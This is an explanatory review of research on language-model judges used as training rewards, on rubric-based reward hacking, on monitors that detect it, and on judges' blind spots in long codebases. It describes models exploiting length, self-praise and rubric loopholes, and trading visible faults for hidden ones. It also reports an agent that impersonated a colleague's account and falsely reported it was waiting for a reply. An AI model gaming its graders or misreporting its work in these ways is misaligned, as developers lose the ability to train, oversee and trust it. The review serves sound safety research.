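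Suppose the bus report makes 50 factual claims and 10 are wrong. If a copy of the model that wrote it would make 7 of the same mistakes, it can catch at most 3 of the errors without consulting sources. A model from another developer may also be wrong about 20% of the time, but if its mistakes are unrelated, it will share only about 2 of the 10 and could catch about 8. Models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

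Giving the judge outside evidence avoids the problem for claims that can be checked. If the judge has the battery manufacturer's price list, it doesn't matter what either copy believed about the price. For other questions, such as whether the recommendation makes sense, a developer could have a same-family judge and an outside judge grade a few dozen reports that experts have already graded. If the same-family judge is more generous and the experts agree with the outside judge, switching is worth the extra cost.

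## What happens when a biased judge supplies the training reward?

A small bias does little harm when a judge picks one winner from a batch, but it can do much more harm when a model trains on the judge's scores for hundreds of steps, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge favours. In several 2026 experiments, the training judge's score kept rising while independent measures of quality stalled or fell. The models were small and their answers typically ran from hundreds to a few thousand words, so applying the results to a 25-page bus report is an extrapolation.

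### The arithmetic of a single pick

Whether a judge favours length depends on the model and the prompt, but length makes a convenient example because it is easy to count. Suppose an agent writes 16 versions of the bus report, and a judge scores each one like this:

reward = quality + 0.3 × length + noise

Quality, length and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Being one standard deviation longer than average raises a report's reward as much as being 0.3 standard deviations better.

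The variance of the reward is 1 + 0.3² + 1 = 2.09, so its standard deviation is 1.45. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning report's expected quality is therefore 1.77/1.45 = 1.22 above average, and its expected length is 0.3 × 1.22 = 0.37 above average.

If the developer averages enough judgments of each report to remove the noise, the reward's standard deviation falls to 1.04. The winner's quality rises to 1.69 above average, and its length rises to 0.51 above average. Averaging doesn't remove the judge's bias toward length, so length still gains 0.3 for every 1 that quality gains. If report length has a standard deviation of about five pages, the winner is about two and a half pages longer than average, compared with about two pages under the noisy judge.

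A judge with neither noise nor bias would have raised quality by 1.77. For a single pick, noise is a much bigger problem than bias, since noise reduced that gain by almost 0.5 and bias reduced it by less than 0.1.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares the scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts with a normal distribution and shows systematic departures, particularly at the extremes, where the winning answers fall. With real scores, the exact gains would differ, but the bias would remain.

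### From one pick to many steps

When a judge that favors longer reports only picks the best of 16, the agent doesn't change, so its next 16 reports will be about as long as the last 16. Training on that judge's rewards makes the agent's reports longer on average. Lengths in the next batch vary around the new average, and the longer reports again get higher rewards.

Quality also rises, and at first it rises faster than length. But an agent eventually runs out of ways to improve a report, while it can always add another page. Suppose the standard deviation of quality among the 16 reports has fallen from 1 to 0.2, while the variation in length and the noise are unchanged. The next pick then raises quality by only 0.07 and length by 0.50, although the judge's bias is still 0.3.

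GRPO can amplify this effect because the usual version divides each attempt's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rubric Dropout*. If four reports score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the last gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If four equally good reports score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 because the last is slightly longer, they get the same values. So when the attempts in a group are equally good, a small bias can supply the entire training signal.

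Researchers had studied this problem before rubrics became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised models against a "proxy" reward model and scored the results with a "gold" reward model that stood in for true quality. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning had to move the model further from its starting point than best-of-n selection did for the same amount of optimisation, but the proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under both methods. Training is therefore dangerous mainly because it can optimise much further than picking the best of 16 candidates.

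Length was an early example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal et al., 2023) studied training on human preferences in three settings and found that longer answers accounted for most of the gain in reward. Rewarding length alone produced most of the improvement that training on human preferences normally brings.

### A bias planted on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows an answer's true quality or which of the judge's biases the model has learned to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. Another checked for a single feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward if the feature was present. The sum has the same form as the arithmetic above, and the researchers could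 track its two parts separately.

One study trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions and on health questions. For each task, it tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the feature, starting between step 68 and step 478.

How soon the model exploited a feature depended on whether the feature already went with good answers. Early in training, words and blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and in three runs the model began exploiting them within about 120 steps. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that a model would probably find a bias towards length early, because longer answers usually cover more.

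A milder bias gave little protection. The researchers repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and the model discovered the features in the same order. Once it had found a feature, its use of that feature spread at almost the same speed whatever the bonus.

The damage varied with the type of bias. On HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without the planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with a bias towards particular words raised the score only to 44.4, losing most of the gain. Training with a bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1, well below the untrained model's score.

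The researchers also built an agent that reads the training logs and estimates when the exploitation began. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Across the six runs, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, because a single self-praising answer can look harmless until one compares early answers with late ones. The agent only detects the problem and doesn't fix it, and the researchers tested it only on runs with one planted bias. The "clean" score also comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, so the experiment can't reveal that model's own biases.

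### Rubrics that pay for mentions

A rubric can mislead training even if the judge applies it correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes small models trained to answer medical questions, with a reward that added up a judge's separate rulings on each criterion. The researchers scored the trained models on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score under criteria written for each question, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which hadn't supplied the training reward, judged both.

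The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B under different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
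| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the ordinary sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28 points. The answers grew to four times their original length of about 3,000 characters. One trained model wrote 10,900 characters in response to just "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

The researchers traced the cause by editing 300 answers from the untrained model and rescoring them. Naming one more relevant item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, no more than paraphrasing did. A model can therefore earn a higher reward by dropping the key advice and mentioning one more item. For example, a bus report could omit its recommendation and make up the points by naming three battery suppliers.

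ProRubric, the proposed remedy, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids stated failures, such as delaying urgent care. This recovered about 11 of the 28 lost points of appropriateness without reducing coverage. Answers still averaged 9,800 characters because the reward still adds up across groups. Scoring the whole checklist at once worked just as well in medicine, so the important change seems to be no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

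The harm didn't extend to every subject. Two outside judges that compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in writing and dialogue. They disagreed in science, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it 90% of the time. A developer who used only one of these judges would have been confident in a result that the other contradicted.

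### A score that peaks and then falls

Yang, Guo and colleagues tracked the decline during training. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks.

For the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's scores rose together until about step 240. Claude's score then peaked at 31% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 points to 44. In science, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, every science answer hit the length limit, and many were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists.

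A constant difference between the judges can't explain a gap that widens during training. Claude may have biases too, and the researchers acknowledge that its errors could change as the answers change, but the empty headings suggest that the decline was real.

Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that a shortcut that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. All attempts at the same question are scored on the same criteria, so they stay comparable. Dropping about half of the criteria raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts did worse than making no change.

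Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Without dropout, the model's best scores were 31.2 and 67.5, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have done better than one who kept going with dropout. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score doesn't show the decline.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) proposes a warning sign of reward hacking that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of when a panel of stronger judges gave its highest score.

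### Attacking a rubric before training

Language models write many of the rubrics used in training, and some of those rubrics reward false answers. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. One task asks for a precise probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents supplied contain no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%". An attacking model answered 0.0% and scored 100, while an honest answer that explained why no figure was possible scored 36.

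The researchers counted a rubric as having failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of the 150 tasks in the main comparison. On 45 of the hardest tasks, even the best model's rubrics failed 36% of the time, but rubrics that faithfully followed the researchers' statement of what the evidence allowed never failed.

The exact failure rates are uncertain. When the researchers kept one model's 45 rubrics, the attacks and the scores fixed and changed only the set-up that decided whether an answer was dishonest, the failure rate was 33%, 76% or 67%. The attacker also saw the rubric, whereas a model in training has to find the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error. The study stress-tested rubrics without a training run, so it did not measure how often a model would find the same loopholes.

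*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to repair rubrics before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If another model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. The repaired rubrics had almost the same number of criteria.

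The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 chat requests. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other automatic methods. The evidence that the method prevents reward hacking is indirect and rests partly on the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with the repaired rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 11.9 points but the length-controlled rate by only 4.7. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from longer answers, although the length correction can also remove credit that longer answers deserve. For the smallest model, the two gains were almost equal.

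### Paying for caution or for coverage

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Refuse to Richness* that rewarding only well-supported claims, which a developer might do to prevent padding and invention, teaches a model to say less. They trained the same models on 4,000 prompts with different rewards. The grounding reward was 1 if every sentence in the answer had support and 0 otherwise. The coverage reward measured how many of the key points the answer included. The mixed reward gave a weight of 0.5 to grounding, 0.4 to coverage and 0.1 to whether a judge preferred the answer to the untrained model's.

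The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on tests of long-form factual answers.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers made a quarter fewer claims and left out more of what the question required. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. With the grounding reward, its claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6 and its coverage fell by more than half.

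Part of this trade-off comes from the all-or-nothing measure. If 21.4% of answers with 16 claims are fully supported, and every claim is equally likely to be supported, each claim has about a 91% chance of support. At the same accuracy, about 32% of answers with 11.7 claims would pass, so making fewer claims could explain roughly half of the rise to 41.2%. This estimate is rough because it treats claims as independent and the published figures average over several tests, but it fits the finding that support for individual claims changed much less than the other measures.

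An all-or-nothing reward would be almost useless for long reports. With each claim passing 91% of the time, a report with 50 claims would pass less than once in a hundred attempts. In most groups of 16 attempts, every report would score zero and the agent would learn nothing. Occasionally, it would learn only that a very short report can pass.

The mixed reward improved both models in both respects compared with their untrained versions, but it produced far fewer fully supported answers than the grounding reward did. The two goals also conflict for a human writer with a fixed amount of knowledge. The trade-off may be milder for a research agent than for a model that answers from memory, because the agent can look up evidence for the claims it adds.

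### What a length penalty moves

Developers know about the length bias and can subtract points for longer answers, which does shorten them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B against a reward model and subtracted a fixed amount for every 100 tokens. They tested three settings, including one with no penalty, using four random seeds for each.

With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident in tone, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty probably caused both shifts.

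Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. A reward model that favours length usually favours other features too, and removing one bias still lets the trained model exploit the others. In the arithmetic above, the judge might also add 0.2 for a confident tone. Subtracting 0.3 × length would cancel the bias towards length, but the 0.2 would remain, and training would keep making answers sound more confident. The two features may also be linked directly, since cutting caveats makes an answer both shorter and more confident in tone.

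The researchers reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. They also proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can tell the two outcomes apart, because those answers come from before training and the substitute bias appears only in what the model writes afterward. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward, then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

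Some results with length control are better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a reward that depends on an answer's length relative to others in its group. It reports that models used fewer tokens while keeping or improving their performance, both on tasks with checkable answers and in training against a reward model. A relative penalty adapts better to each question than a fixed penalty per token, because a question that needs 25 pages will have long attempts throughout its group.

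Shortening answers can also fail to fix the underlying fault. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The model had learned to mention items that earn credit and neglect the important decision, and it kept doing so in the shorter answers. For the bus report, a page limit would stop an agent from adding six pages of history but wouldn't make it consider the depot's power supply.

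### What a stronger judge leaves behind

Better judges help more. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked each criterion that, according to the training judge, the model had learned to satisfy during training. The table shows how often all three found the criterion unmet. It also shows how much the model's overall quality changed on a 7-point scale when GPT-5.4 or a similar judge, without a rubric, compared its answers with the untrained model's.

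| Subject | Training judge | New credit that all three rejected | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, and they didn't become more frequent during training. But both judges made much the same kinds of errors, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement as the whole, inferring a statement the answer never made, or giving credit for mentioning the right topic.

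Quality still fell with the strong judge. In medicine, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers 86% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers 78% of the time without it. The trained model's answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They scored higher on completeness but lower on factual correctness, relevance and, above all, conciseness.

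The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A stronger judge applies such a rubric more faithfully, so it rewards every extra item. However, the prompt for the comparison without a rubric explicitly mentioned conciseness and padding, so some of the preference for shorter answers came from the instructions.

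Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) present the most optimistic evidence in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks, using judges with very different prices. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average within one point of those trained with the best judge tested. Gemma cost about $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, and they didn't train any model with Claude, so the comparison doesn't show that the two would be equally good judges for training.

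Agreement with stronger judges didn't reliably predict which judge would work well for training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B each agreed with the reference judges at an F1 of about 0.76. Gemma was among the best training judges, but when Qwen3-8B judged the training of a copy of itself, the copy ended up worse than before training.

These results fit the arithmetic if the cheap judges' errors were mostly noise, which training averages out. They are weaker evidence about bias in the rubric, because Plesner and colleagues evaluated the trained models by having stronger judges apply the same kind of rubric. A model that had learned to pack its answers with items the rubric credits would have looked like a success. The coverage score in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was measured the same way, and it rose while appropriateness collapsed.

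## Would these biases corrupt training on work that takes weeks?

These biases would probably corrupt training if a judge's verdict on the finished work were the only reward. Judges miss some kinds of fault much more often than others, so training would teach an agent to avoid mainly the faults that judges catch. Nobody knows how much damage this would do, because the training experiments used answers of a few pages, and the tests on work closer in size to weeks of output involved no training.

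"Weeks" can mean human time or the agent's running time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, rates a task by how long it takes a human expert. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person three weeks may take an agent a few days. For the judge, the amount of work the agent submits matters more than either duration.

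### From a few pages to a whole codebase

The post *cyborg evals* describes two large projects built with coding agents. Anthropic had a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler largely unsupervised. Paul Biggar, who has a doctorate in compiler design, used Claude Code to build a compiler for the Darklang language in one to two weeks. He estimated it would have taken him at least two years unassisted.

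Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested judges on software of this scale in *PROBE*. Their 20 public projects average 57,000 lines, or 570,000 tokens at 10 tokens a line. The largest has about 123,000 lines, or 1.2 million tokens. The table compares these lengths with those of the work in other experiments. Its lengths for the code and the medical answers are estimates at four characters a token.

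| Work judged | Length (tokens) | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers after training on a judge's scores | About 2,500 | Whether quality rose with the reward |
| Code changes in CRBugBench | About 1,900 (median) | Known bugs found |
| Texts with errors planted at chosen depths | 1,000 to 8,000 | Whether the judge preferred the correct copy |
| Research reports and surveys in LongJudgeBench | 10,000 to 29,000 (averages) | Agreement with experts |
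| The longest set of agent logs | 286,000 (median) | Diagnosis of the failure |
| Codebases in PROBE | 570,000 (average) | Bugs found that maintainers later fixed |

Only one row in the table involves training, and the medical answers it covers are among the shortest texts listed. An average PROBE codebase is more than 200 times as long.

Unlike the tests on code changes, PROBE also gives judges no diff to show them which lines to examine. Paina and colleagues took a snapshot of each project on 1 January 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs in the snapshots that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents then searched the snapshots without knowing about the fixes. When an agent had to audit a whole repository in one session, it reported a handful of findings and stopped, and recall was under 1%. A typical project had about 120 of these bugs, so the agent found roughly one. Earlier systems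 built for finding bugs reached 3.2% recall at best.

Most of the faults these agents reported were real. A panel of models tried to demonstrate a sample of the findings on real input and confirmed 84% of those that matched no maintainer's fix. The reference list also has errors, because the researchers checked 100 of its entries by hand and rejected 12. But a judge that finds one bug in 120 can't usefully compare two codebases, even if that bug is real.

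### Ten defects against twelve

Suppose two agents each build software to schedule a city's overnight bus charging. One version has 10 defects and the other has 12. The judge finds each defect with probability *p*, independently of the others, and prefers the version in which it found fewer. How often does it pick the better version?

The judge expects to find 10*p* defects in the first version and 12*p* in the second, a difference of 2*p*. The variance of that difference is 22*p*(1 − *p*). If the difference is roughly normal, the better version wins with probability

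Φ(2*p* / √(22*p*(1 − *p*)))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The table also shows the result for versions ten times as large, with 100 and 120 defects.

| Chance of finding each defect | Picks the better version, 10 against 12 defects | Picks the better version, 100 against 120 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 98% |
| 30% | 61% | 81% |
| 10% | 56% | 67% |

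Misses weaken the signal without reversing it if they are equally likely for both kinds of version. At a 10% chance of detection, the judge is right only slightly more often than a coin flip. A developer would need about 21 times as many comparisons as at a 70% chance to be equally sure which kind of version is better.

Length also helps the judge if the number of defects grows in proportion to the size of the work, because there are more of them to count. A judge with 10% recall on the large versions then does nearly as well as one with 70% recall on the small ones. This doesn't apply when a single fault determines whether the work is acceptable, as when a scheduler leaves half the buses uncharged.

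It is worse if the judge misses some kinds of fault more often than others. Suppose it finds 70% of local faults, such as a wrong comparison inside one function, but only 10% of faults between modules, such as one module recording energy in kilowatt-hours and another reading it as watt-hours. The first version has 8 local faults and 2 between modules, and the second has 2 local faults and 10 between modules. On average the judge finds 5.8 faults in the first and 2.4 in the second, so it picks the second, which has more faults, about 97% of the time. Averaging more verdicts would raise that rate.

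If the reward falls by one point for each fault the judge finds, removing a local fault raises the reward by 0.7 points on average, and adding a fault between modules lowers it by 0.1. An agent could therefore increase its reward with a change that removes one local fault and creates six between modules. In practice, an agent can make this kind of trade by having a program ignore an error instead of crashing, which turns an obvious fault into a wrong charging schedule that appears later.

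If an agent could remove the local faults without making anything else worse, training would leave the other faults in place, and the software would still improve. The biases cause harm when the agent has limited time or can hide a fault more easily than it can fix it.

### Blind spots that judges share

Agents miss some kinds of bugs more often than others. In PROBE, local errors such as wrong arithmetic and wrong comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a kind of input the software should accept, made up 8% of the agents' findings but 18% of the maintainers' fixes. All the agents reported a similar mix. An agent trained on these agents' verdicts would have more reason to get its arithmetic right than to handle every input that users send.

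Repeating the audit would not correct this. Findings from separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with one another a median of 6.3 times as much as they did with the maintainers' fixes, even within a single type of bug.

Security reviews show the same thing across models. Yang, Yang and colleagues tested eight agents on 265 known flaws. On average, the agents found 73% of memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and 52% of logic errors. All eight agents missed the same 23 flaws, 13 of which were logic errors. If each agent had found only 52% of all the flaws and their misses had been independent, we would expect fewer than one flaw to be missed by all eight. So their misses overlap, and a panel of several judges would share them.

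About a third of the logic errors come from V8, the project on which the agents did worst, so V8 explains part of the difference between the two kinds of flaw. Outside V8, every agent still did worse on logic errors, by 4 to 22 points, though several of those gaps could be due to chance.

PROBE's evidence comes mostly from code that people wrote before 2025. Agents may make a different mix of mistakes, which judges might find easier or harder to catch. Harder seems more likely if the judge is a copy of the agent, because copies of a model share mistakes.

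### One grade, few attempts and late symptoms

Training averages out noise over many attempts, and long tasks allow fewer of them. An agent can make 1,440 one-minute attempts in the time one day-long attempt takes. A developer can run attempts in parallel, but each day-long attempt still uses a day of computing.

Having few attempts also limits how far a model can learn to exploit a bias. In the experiment with planted biases, the small model sometimes needed hundreds of steps to begin exploiting them, and a run on week-long tasks might stop well before that. But developers also train the same agents on thousands of shorter tasks, and if the agents learn to exploit biases there, the habit can carry over.

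The reward for a long task also covers more decisions. Suppose a project involves 100 independent decisions, and each adds an amount to the reward with a standard deviation of 1. The total reward then has a standard deviation of 10. If the agent makes one decision a full standard deviation better than average, the total rises by only a tenth of its standard deviation. That effect is hard to detect among 16 attempts, and the number of attempts required grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

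A habit that the agent repeats at every decision is much easier to detect than a single choice. Suppose the agent writes a reassuring comment above each function, and the judge overrates each function by 0.2 as a result. Over 100 functions, this adds 20 to the reward, or two standard deviations. Good habits add up in the same way, so from a single grade on long work, the agent learns habits much faster than individual choices, and it learns habits that the judge overrates as readily as habits that improve the work.

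The grade may not reflect the agent's own choices. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of a hand-built team of agents. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. A judge that read only the answer would have attributed the failure to the agents.

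They also studied 95 failed runs. The fault that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom followed after another 67% of the run's length. At those proportions, a mistake made on the third day of a 14-day project would show more than nine days later. That is a long extrapolation from runs that typically had between 9 and 33 steps. Claude also did the annotation.

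For example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A judge that graded only the outcome would see that the agent had copied nothing and would lower the reward for every step equally, including the sensible ones. It might not notice the renamed account.

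A judge that read the whole log could do better. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge reading this unused evidence is among the controls that would address most of the failures. They based this on what such a judge could have seen and didn't run one. In other researchers' experiments with long logs, judges often stopped reading too early.

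Grading at intermediate points would assign credit more accurately, because training could reward good work on the third day without also rewarding bad work on the ninth. But the judge would then grade the third day's work before its faults had shown, and some faults stay hidden long after delivery. From the rate of fixes, Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers will fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the bugs in the study's snapshots within five years, so even a developer who waited 18 months to grade the work would have seen fewer than half of them.

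### Reviewing the work in pieces

PROBE's judges had roughly ten times the recall when Paina and colleagues divided each codebase across several sessions. They gave each of the most complex files its own session and grouped the rest by directory, up to 60,000 tokens at a time. An average project took 37 sessions. The best recall, 20.8%, came from GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort.

Reviewing a codebase in pieces is also affordable. The GPT-5.6 Sol audits cost about $59 per codebase. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, at its highest setting tested, reached 17.3% recall for less than $7, so using it to grade 16 versions of a codebase would cost about $105. Recall was higher largely because the audits reported more findings. The correlation between recall and the number of findings was 0.94, while precision hardly changed.

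The tenfold gain is an average over all the bugs, so it doesn't show whether this approach catches faults that involve more than one piece. Each session covered about six of the 223 files. If a fault involved two files chosen at random, the chance that both were in the same session would be about 2% to 3%. However, the researchers also gave each session access to the whole repository, short extracts from functions that called the code under review or that it called, and a summary of the project's design and the inputs it supports. A judge could therefore follow a link from one module to another if it had a reason to.

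The kinds of bug that the agents found least are a reason for doubt. One is a missing branch for a supported input, which a judge can notice only by comparing the code with requirements stated elsewhere in the project. The agents reported comparatively few of these bugs even though the summary listed the supported inputs. This doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the misses, because part of the gap may come from which bugs users happen to notice and report.

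Prose has the same problem, and a judge can't run it to see if it fails. If the bus report makes 50 factual statements and a developer splits it into five parts of 10 statements each, the two statements fall in different parts for 1,000 of the 1,225 pairs that could contradict each other.

A developer could have the judge read every pair of pieces. That takes 10 readings for the bus report and 666 for an average PROBE codebase. Each of the 666 would be twice as long as a single session, so together they would cost about 36 times as much as reading each session once. Building and running the whole program would be cheaper, and would expose many faults between modules without anyone reading both files. This requires tests or a judge that tries the parts users will need. But Anthropic's evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features when it clicked through applications.

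An experiment could answer this question for code. Researchers would plant faults that involve two files, each correct on its own, such as the mismatch between kilowatt-hours and watt-hours. As a control, they would also plant faults of similar difficulty within single files. They would then run the audit once with both files in the same session and once with the files in different sessions. If separating the files lowered recall only for the two-file faults, reviewing in pieces would be increasing the total number of misses and spreading them less evenly across the two kinds of fault.

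METR's definition of a long task suggests that these faults matter most in work that takes weeks. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical example is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. Reviewing in pieces suits work that is long only because there is a lot of it, but the faults specific to METR's long tasks are more likely to lie between the pieces.

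### Do judges improve faster than the work grows?

Several faults already measured in judges could get worse on a codebase that an agent builds over weeks. Yang, He and colleagues found that judges did worse on private code and on bugs that aren't visible in the diff. An agent's new codebase will be at least as unfamiliar to the judge as private code, and it has more places for such bugs. In a large submission, documentation and tests that don't address the main need can also impress a judge, as the off-topic research reports in LongJudgeBench apparently did. Judges' preference for their own wrong answers grew with model size in Alibaba's Qwen models, and developers will want large models to judge the hardest work. Only the findings on code come from realistic work, so applying the other two to codebases is guesswork.

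Other evidence is more reassuring. GPT-5.6 stayed accurate with sources of up to at least 32,000 tokens, and repository size made no clear difference to recall in CRBugBench. The CRBugBench result helps a developer who reviews each of an agent's changes as it arrives, but not one who submits the finished project as one very large change.

The strongest argument against lasting harm is how quickly models are improving. With the same software and reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol found 58 security flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed and failed to find four that the older model had found. That is a net gain of 54 out of 265, or about 20 percentage points of recall.

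A rough calculation compares this pace with the growth of the work. Over five months, the best top-five recall in CRBugBench rose enough to multiply the odds of detection by 2.8. Each one-standard-deviation increase in diff size multiplied the odds by 0.591. If such an increase means four times as many lines, five months of improvement would offset a roughly 15-fold increase in diff size. The tasks that the best agents can complete have been doubling in length about every four months, so they would grow only about two and a half times over the same period.

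In that calculation, the judges' improvement easily makes up for the growth of the tasks, but much of it came from reporting more findings. If only the top finding counts, the improvement makes up for only a doubling of diff size, slightly less than the growth of the tasks. The calculation also assumes that diff size grows at the same rate as the human time a task takes. It doesn't account for which bugs the newer judges still miss, which can matter more than how many they find, as the 97% example above shows.

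### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds longer tasks and open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

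The models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

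In the second task, models judge arguments, with no tests to run and no answer key. The results are direct evidence that current models are worse than people at grading at least one kind of work that nobody can check automatically. But the models' poorer grading may come from noise or bias, and only bias would steadily push training in the wrong direction. The results also don't show whether longer arguments are harder to score.

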